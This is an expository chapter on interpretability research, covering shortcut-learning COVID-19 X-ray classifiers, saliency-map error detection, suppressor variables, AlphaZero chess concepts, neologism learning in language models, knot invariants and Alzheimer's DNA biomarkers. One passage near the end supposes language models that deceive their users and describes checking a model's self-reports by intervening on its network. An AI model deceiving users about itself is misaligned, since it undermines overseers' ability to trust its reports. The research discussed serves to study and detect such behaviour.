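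DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, which included all the COVID-19 cases, with 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from these sources but only 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Valencia images generalized no better. Their AUC fell from 0.995 on new images from Valencia to 0.70 on the first dataset. In the Valencia data too, the COVID-19 images and the others came from separate collections, although both collections were from the same region.

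A drop like this can have other causes. Complex networks may be more prone to shortcuts, but simpler models had the same problem. The labels could also explain the drop, because Valencia's came from laboratory tests and an infected patient's X-ray may look normal. But the gap remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

To find out what the networks used, the team made heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the letter marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the corners of the picture or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to recognise COVID-19.

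The team also trained generative networks to redraw COVID-negative X-rays as positive ones, and the reverse. The networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as the real disease would, but also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. They learned from the images without access to the classifiers, so their changes showed what a classifier could use. The classifiers usually assigned the redrawn images to the new class, so they must have responded to some of the changes. But this test can't show whether they responded to the lungs, the markers or both, because the networks changed both at once.

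DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to test how particular features affected the model's prediction. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to 50%, while for the positive one it fell only slightly, to about 99%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the probability, though it stayed below 1%. These figures come from single examples, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect but not how often it determines the prediction.

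### What the explanation added to the external test

Tests on the Valencia images had already shown that the networks failed on images from elsewhere, and anyone who knew where the training images came from had reason to expect this. The explanations showed the likely cause of the failure, as they had with the horse classifier.

DeGrave and colleagues also questioned the performance that remained. In both datasets, the positive and negative images differed in how the patients were positioned. A network that relies on positioning will therefore keep part of its score in Valencia, and that test can't reveal a shortcut that works at both sites. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it directly. For example, they showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray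 beam at either site, but not how much the COVID-19 classifiers depended on this information.

*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its home hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether they can tell a dataset's COVID-19 images from the rest. The networks could do this in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had compiled. Heatmaps tend to miss shortcuts like sharpness and contrast.

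According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was rare or nonexistent. Janizek warned that such a system might appear to work well on a few X-rays, but that its problems become clear only over many images.

### Can a heatmap show that one diagnosis is wrong?

Showing doctors a heatmap next to each prediction is meant to help them notice, patient by patient, when the model has relied on the wrong part of an image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether the location of a heatmap contains enough information to do this. The study trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested them on other NIH images and on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray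 showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

The team scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

*E* = (share of the heatmap inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heatmap, *E* is 1.5. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for correct and wrong findings alike. The table gives the probability that a correct finding scored higher than a wrong one, first by *E* and then by the network's confidence, meaning how far its output was above the threshold for flagging a finding:

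| Test site | Heatmap on the chest (*E*) | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Chance is 0.5, so *E* was informative only in Hanoi, and even there it was less informative than confidence. Combining the two didn't help. At NIH, after the team accounted for confidence, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so adding *E* to an error detector tuned at NIH made it worse in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the different mix of findings at each hospital.

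The result makes sense if most false alarms come from something in the chest that resembles disease. *E* could expose a network that relies on a marker in the corner of the image, but not one that mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour. A radiologist might learn more from a heatmap than a single number can capture, but the study did not test this. It showed that a heatmap that highlights a medically sensible place is no reason to trust a diagnosis.

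### When a correct model needs an irrelevant feature

The opposite inference, that a model is faulty if its important features have nothing to do with the disease, is also unsafe. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that even the best possible model may need such features. Suppose that a disease adds 1 to a measurement *X*₁, which also contains noise, and that a second measurement *X*₂ records the noise alone. Let *Y* be 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, and let *N* be the noise, which is equally likely to be 2 or 3 whether or not the patient is sick:

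| Patient | *Y* | *N* | *X*₁ = *Y* + *N* | *X*₂ = *N* | *X*₁ − *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

*X*₂ alone is useless for diagnosis because each of its values is as common among the sick as among the healthy. *X*₁ alone is sometimes ambiguous, since a reading of 3 may come from a sick patient with little noise or a healthy patient with more noise. But *X*₁ − *X*₂ always gives the correct diagnosis. Statisticians call *X*₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that isn't associated with the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

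For the first patient, integrated gradients with a reference value of zero gives *X*₁ a share of 4 and *X*₂ a share of −3, which sum to the output of 1. A high *X*₂ is not a sign of health, though a reader could easily conclude that it is from the negative share. The share can also be far larger than in this example. If the noise in the two measurements is only partly shared, the best linear model gives *X*₂ a weight of −*cs*₁/*s*₂ per unit of weight on *X*₁, where *c* is the correlation between the two noises and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. With *c* = 0.5 and ten times as much noise in *X*₁ as in *X*₂, the weight is −5.

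Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model has to use age to judge whether a patient's pressure is unusual. An attribution will then show age as important. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease may reject a sound model, and one who doesn't know this may come to believe that age is a risk factor.

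The problem affects most of the common methods, including SHAP, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. It also affects readable models, since an additive model may have a curve for a suppressor. The asthma term is not an example of this problem, because asthma was associated with a lower death rate in the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors mislead people in practice. The frequency may vary a great deal between fields.

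Deleting the feature doesn't help either, because the model gets worse without *X*₂ and the test therefore confirms that *X*₂ is important. Changing the feature's value has a similar limitation. If someone raises *X*₂ by 1 in the patient's file, the output falls by 1. But if the noise itself rises by 1, both measurements rise and the output stays the same.

DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap was a change of the first kind, an edit to the file. It proved that the output depended on the marker, but that could in principle be harmless, for example if a network used the marker to identify the X-ray machine and correct for its brightness. Two more findings are needed to conclude that the networks used a shortcut. Looking at the data showed that marker styles differed between the positive and negative sources, and the external test showed that the networks did much worse on images from elsewhere.

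Defenders of attribution can reply that it is meant to describe the model, not the disease. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". An attribution answers the first. The model in the table does subtract *X*₂, so on this view the attribution is faithful and the mistake is to read it as a statement about patients. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses. But they object that people want explanations to judge models, make discoveries or choose treatments, which also requires knowing how each feature relates to the outcome.

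They recommend methods that take the data into account. One of these, Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the output of a linear model. In the table, the output equals *Y*, which is unrelated to *X*₂, so Pattern gives *X*₂ a score of zero. This protects a doctor from mistaking *X*₂ for a sign of health. But an engineer who relied on Pattern alone would not learn that the model's diagnoses will go wrong if the sensor that records *X*₂ breaks.

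## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Doctors could criticise the pneumonia and COVID-19 models because they already knew which features ought to matter. Chess players are less able to criticise the best chess programs, which have played better than any person since the late 1990s. When a program and a grandmaster disagree about a move, the grandmaster is usually wrong. Players mostly use these programs to look up the best move in a particular position, which may not help them in the next one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract more general ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's best players.

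AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and pick the most promising move. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lack.

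### Finding a concept in the activations

The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. TCAV makes the same assumption, but its users start with examples of a concept they can name, such as stripes. Nobody can supply examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's search to produce the examples.

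They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was slightly stronger (75 rating points, enough to score about 61% against the other), so these positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that the search had chosen and a sequence that it had rejected, and recorded the network's activations after every move. They then looked for a list of weights *v*, one for each number in a layer of the network:

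minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ holds the activations after move *t* of the chosen sequence, *z*⁻ₜ holds those of the rejected sequence, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The inequality therefore requires the chosen sequence to score at least as high along *v* at every step. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. (Setting all of them to zero would also satisfy the inequality, so the calculation needs a minimum gap between the two sides to give a useful answer.)

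Suppose the layer had only three numbers. After the first move, they are (4, 2, 5) in the chosen sequence and (4, 3, 3) in the rejected one. After the second move, they are (1, 6, 4) and (1, 5, 2). The first number is always the same in both sequences. The second is lower in the chosen sequence after one move and higher after two. Only the third is higher in the chosen sequence both times, so *v* would give weight to that number alone. The real layers contain 16,384 numbers, and many directions fit a single pair of sequences by accident. The team excluded some of these by adding rejected sequences that branch off at later moves. They also reversed the inequality for plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

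### Which concepts are worth teaching

A direction found this way may fit only one position. For each direction, the team therefore searched for other positions where, after every move, AlphaZero's chosen sequence scored at least as high along *v* as a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes. A prototype can serve as a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The team next tested whether another network could learn from the prototypes. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training, which agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the others. Students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50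 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. But they also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The teachability requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The team then removed concepts that people probably had already. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. A concept counts as new if the directions from AlphaZero's games can reproduce it more closely:

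novelty(*v*) = min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

The *h*ᵢ are directions from human games, the *a*ᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and the coefficients βᵢ and γᵢ are the values that bring the sums closest to *v*. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

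In one late layer of the network, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. But a positive score doesn't prove that an idea is new to people. The score describes how AlphaZero's network represents the games people have played, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

### The test on four players

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

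| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 47% afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The published figure for player 4 is 6 points, which is what you get by dividing both scores by 16.

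Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and with this average and this mix of rises and falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. A cruder check counts only whether each score rose or fell. If each of the ten concepts whose score changed had been as likely to fall as to rise, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but four players are too few to rule it out, and the authors present the result as a proof of concept.

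Even if the improvement was real, it may not have come from the concepts. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions could have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. It would have helped to have a control group study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test, just as some of the student networks trained on random positions. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its moves, but not that they learned the particular concepts the method had found.

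### A concept or a better eye?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, giving White the same position the grandmaster chose, except that Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade players normally avoid because they count it as nine points for six. Here the sacrifice leaves White better, but it would lose if Black's pawn had not moved to h6.

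This is a good explanation of the bishop move. It includes a counterfactual (the same position with the pawn on its original square) that anyone with a chess program can check. But it came from people studying AlphaZero's calculations for this position, and it doesn't mention the direction *v*. The concept is supposed to be what this puzzle shares with others, which is much harder to state. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan includes sacrificing a pawn in front of White's own king, which the player called "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description fits many good plans, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also measured how the concept relates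 to concepts with human names, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrow the concept down but don't define it.

The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Nobody had given the players a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. Their improvement is therefore better evidence that they learned to spot certain moves than that they learned a concept they could state. To test whether they learned the concept itself, researchers could mix new puzzles from several concepts and ask the players to sort them by concept.

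Getting better at recognising good moves may be all that a player needs. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, and a player can win games with a skill that is hard to put into words. But other people can't check or criticise an idea that nobody can state, and a player who has only a feel for it may not notice when it doesn't apply.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid having to describe the concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) addresses the problem of how to describe them. Kim, who also worked on the chess study, had called for a shared language with machines in the 2022 talk. The paper assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. If researchers find a neuron that responds to positive reviews and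 name it the "sentiment neuron", the name encourages them to assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they don't yet know what the neuron tracks. It would also be shorter than a description, and people could combine it with existing words, as "house" and "boat" combine in "houseboat".

Some evidence from chess supports the premise. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers. Human concepts are therefore harder to detect in the deeper layers, but the study doesn't show which concepts, if any, have replaced them.

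To make a new word, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add an entry to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the new word gets an embedding of its own. The researchers write prompts that contain the word and pair each prompt *x* with a response *y*⁺ that fits the intended meaning and a response *y*⁻ that doesn't. They then adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the fitting responses more likely. One standard way is to minimise the average of

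−log σ( β [ log( *p*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( *p*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

where *p* is the probability of a response with the current embedding, *p*₀ is its probability with the starting embedding, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the fitting response gains probability relative to the other. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, prompts without the new word work exactly as before.

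Two of their three demonstrations convey a human concept to a model. Gemma, a small Google model, never kept to the requested length on the test prompts when asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. When a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request, many more responses had the right length. Another trained word stands for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly answers 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. Adding the new word to the prompt made the guesses much more varied and raised that chance sharply.

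In the remaining demonstration, people learn from the machine, which is the direction that matters for understanding. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a word, *good*ₘ, on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma then scored "extremely *good*ₘ" responses 3.8 out of 5 on average, and "extremely not *good*ₘ" responses 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not *good*ₘ, it refused. Refusals had often received the lowest scores, so the word captured part of Gemma's scoring. But the researchers could see this by reading the scores, so they learned little from the word.

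### Asking a model what the word means

A follow-up study focuses more on the machine-to-human direction. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and then asked the model what each word meant. To check a description, they replaced the word with it in the prompt and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. A plausible self-explanation therefore fails the test if it doesn't have the same effect on the model's behaviour as the word.

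They scored each result as a share of the difference between the model's normal responses and the training examples. The trained words reproduced 92% of the difference on average, although the word for long answers reproduced only 36%. Long descriptions reproduced 83%, and the first synonym the model offered reproduced 25%. Gemini, another language model, wrote the long descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. It may have used the style of those answers as well as their content. The researchers suspect this happened with the word that made Gemma use "like" more often. An accurate description is therefore not necessarily evidence that a model can report on itself.

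Gemma surprised the team by offering "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the team asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of responses from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, but supporting that label would require a comparison with people, some of whom might also give a short answer to such an odd request.

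They also tested whether new words can be combined by training three together: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that a Gemini model would find more probable. Requests for more probable answers succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When all three concepts were requested at once, the new words had a combined score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the examples. But for short answers alone, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the new word 74%. The new words helped mainly when the concept was hard to convey in other ways, as the argument for them predicts.

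### Are new words necessary?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider several objections. One is that larger models will come to share our concepts, since they already write poems and emails that people find natural. They reply that superhuman systems are likely to widen the gap, because by definition such systems can do things that people don't yet know how to do. Another objection is that complete knowledge of a network's circuits would make new words unnecessary. They reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how it works. Any useful account has to leave out detail, and words do this well because people keep the ones that are neither too specific nor too vague.

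The objection that existing words are enough is harder to dismiss. The authors concede that a long description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept, and defend new words as more concise, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. The bishop puzzle supports the objection, since ordinary chess vocabulary was enough to explain the move. But that vocabulary did not capture what the puzzles had in common, and a name for it might have helped the players discuss it.

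But a name alone would not have taught the grandmasters what it meant. The authors distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. A trained embedding changes a model's responses immediately, but a person still has to learn the word from examples, descriptions or practice, as the grandmasters did. So far, the experiments have made a stronger case for using new words to control models, and *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) explores that use.

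### A model that takes part in the explanation

In the lessons, AlphaZero only showed its moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, so they can find out why their first idea fails. In the conversational teaching that Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability, the model also acts unprompted, for example by suggesting what the user should explore next.

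In their hypothetical chess example, a language model with AlphaZero's skill finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. The model introduces a concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what the player can manage alone, and answers questions about them. The player would thus have a teacher as well as a new word, and the teacher could choose the next example in response to a mistake, whereas the grandmasters saw a fixed set of solutions.

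One objection is that a conversation, unlike a heatmap, leaves nothing for other people to inspect. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for the user to correct. But a summary by the same model could repeat whatever was wrong with the lesson. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* warns that asking a model about its own limitations can introduce further errors. Experiments are needed to find out how accurate models' accounts of themselves are.

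Kim and colleagues propose "open-model surgery" for models that might deceive their users. Researchers question the model while disabling or amplifying parts of its network, and check its account of itself against the effects of these interventions. If the account conflicts with those effects, the researchers have a reason to distrust it.

To test whether a lesson worked, they would show the learner new examples, ask which ones contain the concept, and compare the answers with the model's. In chess, the learner would have to recognise the concept in new board positions. This would be a more direct test of whether the concept had been transferred than the puzzles the grandmasters solved. Where nobody can query the model for the right answer, they would instead measure performance on the task itself, such as whether the player's rating rises. A higher rating could mean that the lessons were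 useful, but players can also improve through practice, so this test would need a control group too.

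## From a model to a claim about the world: knots and Alzheimer's blood tests

Mathematicians and doctors need claims that other people can check, whereas a chess player can win with an idea that nobody has put into words. In two projects, researchers trained a neural network, used an explanation to find out which inputs mattered to it, and turned the result into a claim about the subject they were studying. The claim about knots is now a theorem, while the claim about DNA in the blood of people with Alzheimer's disease rests on a pilot study of 106 people.

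### From a network to the slope of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two loops count as the same knot if bending and stretching can turn one into the other without any cutting. Mathematicians describe knots by their invariants, quantities that bending and stretching do not change. One invariant, the signature, comes from algebra and is a whole number that limits which surfaces can have the knot as their edge in four-dimensional space. Other invariants come from geometry. For most knots, the surrounding space has exactly one natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, so measurements such as its volume are also invariants. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that a knot's geometry could predict its signature, although nobody had found a connection.

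They trained a small network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never wrong by more than 2. To find out which measurements mattered, they computed how sensitive the network's error was to each one:

*r*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Here *L* is the size of the error for one knot, *x*ᵢ is measurement *i*, and the sum runs over all *N* knots in the dataset. Three measurements stood out, and a second network that received only those three predicted the signature as well as the first. If the attribution had picked out useless measurements, the second network would have done worse. The mathematicians only needed to know that these three were enough to predict the signature. The result doesn't prove that the first network relied on them.

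The three measurements describe a tube around the knot. Its surface has two natural loops: the meridian, which goes around the tube the short way, and the longitude, which runs along the knot. Cutting along both loops and flattening the surface gives a parallelogram. One side is the longitude, with length λ. The other is the meridian, which mathematicians write as a complex number μ = *a* + *bi*, where *a* is how far that side leans and *b* is its height. The measurements are λ, *a* and *b*, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

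slope(*K*) = Re(λ/μ) = λ*a* / (*a*² + *b*²)

*K* is the knot and Re means the real part of a complex number. The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle. Otherwise, someone who left the meridian at a right angle and walked along the tube would return to the meridian at a different point, and the slope is the number of times they would have gone around the tube.

A straight-line fit that used only the slope also predicted 78% of signatures correctly. The signature is roughly half the slope, as in these two knots:

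| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02*i* | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51*i* | −18.61 | −16 | 2.61 |

### A conjecture that fitted the data and was false

The mathematicians first conjectured that the volume of the space around the knot limits the gap:

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that work for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported this. The team then built about 36,000 knots from braids, choosing the braids to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples.

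Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain why volume alone cannot bound the gap between the slope and twice the signature. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction, and we give them *q* full twists. For large *q*, the slope is about −9*q* and twice the signature is about −8*q*, so the gap is about *q*. But the volume stays below a fixed limit no matter how many twists we add, so with enough twists the gap exceeds any bound that depends only on volume.

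The theorem that they proved has an extra term:

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

The injectivity radius, inj, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Heavy twisting creates such a path, so the bound grows along with the gap. For most knots the radius is not especially small, and a constant *c* of 0.234 would have been large enough for all the knots the team examined.

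Another pattern in the plots turned out to have exceptions. When the signature was large relative to the volume, it always seemed to have the same sign as *a*, and therefore as the slope. The mathematicians constructed exceptions by twisting two groups of strands in opposite directions, which produced knots with a slope of about 4*q* and a signature of about −2*q*.

Their proof also shows why the signature should be about half the slope. An older theorem, by Gordon and Litherland, makes it possible to compute the signature from any surface *F* that has the knot as its edge:

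σ(*K*) = σ(*G*_F) + *n*/2

Here *n* depends on how the edge of the surface winds around the tube, and σ(*G*_F) comes from the shape of the surface. Davies, Juhász and colleagues showed how to build a surface for which *n* is the even number closest to the slope. They also showed that the surface is simple enough to keep σ(*G*_F) below a constant times vol/inj³. Nothing in this argument came from the network, which had received only a list of numbers.

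### How much the attribution contributed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks machine learning contributed little. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two. Conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were a dozen inputs, three of which mattered, and millions of examples. People, rather than the network, worked out the formula for the slope from the three measurements.

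The mathematicians' account partly supports this. Davies and colleagues credit machine learning with revealing the relationship, but they also describe early scatter plots of pairs of invariants, in which the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and *a*. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede considers the attribution method a convenience, pointing out that the team could have searched through combinations of inputs for the most predictive ones. This would have been slow but possible, since a dozen inputs give only 220 sets of three.

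Attribution helped more with the other result in the *Advancing mathematics* paper. That problem was to compute a short polynomial from a graph that could have 362,880 points, too many to understand by looking. Attribution showed that edges of one type mattered more often than expected. The mathematicians had not anticipated this, and the network had not received the edge types as input. The finding led them to a way of splitting the graph into two parts and to a formula for the polynomial, which they proved. Explanations are more useful when there are too many inputs to try one by one, and Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have worked in this case.

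Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people look for promising ideas, from the context of justification, in which they establish whether an idea is true. In Duede's account of the knot theorem, the network belongs to the context of discovery. If its predictions had been poor or the attribution unfaithful, the mathematicians might never have thought of the slope, but the proof would be just as valid. On this view, opacity matters when the network's output is itself the finding, as when a model diagnoses a patient.

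### Fragment length in the blood of Alzheimer's patients

The claim about Alzheimer's disease has not been proved. It comes from *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a report that Goodfire and Prima Mente published in January 2026. Both companies had an interest in the result, because Goodfire is an interpretability company and Prima Mente had developed Pleiades, the model they studied.

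When cells die, some of their DNA enters the blood in short fragments. A fragment's length depends partly on how the cell died and how it had packaged its DNA. Fragments also carry methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Pleiades is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA sequences and their methylation. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used blood DNA from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. The patients and the healthy participants were similar in age and sex. Pleiades converts each fragment into a list of numbers, and a classifier combines these lists, first for each region of the genome and then for each person.

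The researchers expected methylation to be the main signal because earlier studies had linked it to the disease. They first trained probes, small models that predict a known property from Pleiades' activations. The probes recovered methylation and fragment length accurately, and the fragment's position in the genome less well. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the classifier uses it.

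They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into many separate features. They then used gradient attribution to estimate which of these features the diagnosis depended on. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

The team also found that DNA fragments of increasing length lie along a smooth U-shaped curve in the activations. The curve has a distinctive shape near 167 base pairs, the length of DNA that winds around one protein spool and links it to the next. (Goodfire calls the curvature there a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.) This suggests that Pleiades learned something about how cells package DNA. But healthy people's cells package DNA in the same way, so the curve is not evidence about Alzheimer's.

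None of these steps involved changing the fragments and running Pleiades again. A direct test would be to shorten the input fragments, changing their methylation as little as possible, and see whether the predicted diagnosis changed. The researchers instead tested whether they could detect the disease from fragment length without Pleiades.

### The simple model and the second cohort

They computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate features for 81 people, enough that many could match the diagnosis by chance. To reduce this risk, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the data and kept only the 11 features selected in at least 90 of them. They then used a logistic regression on those 11 features to classify 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed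 in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample collection.

The team did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for the pneumonia model, so 0.5 is chance:

| Features | AUROC in the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
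| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

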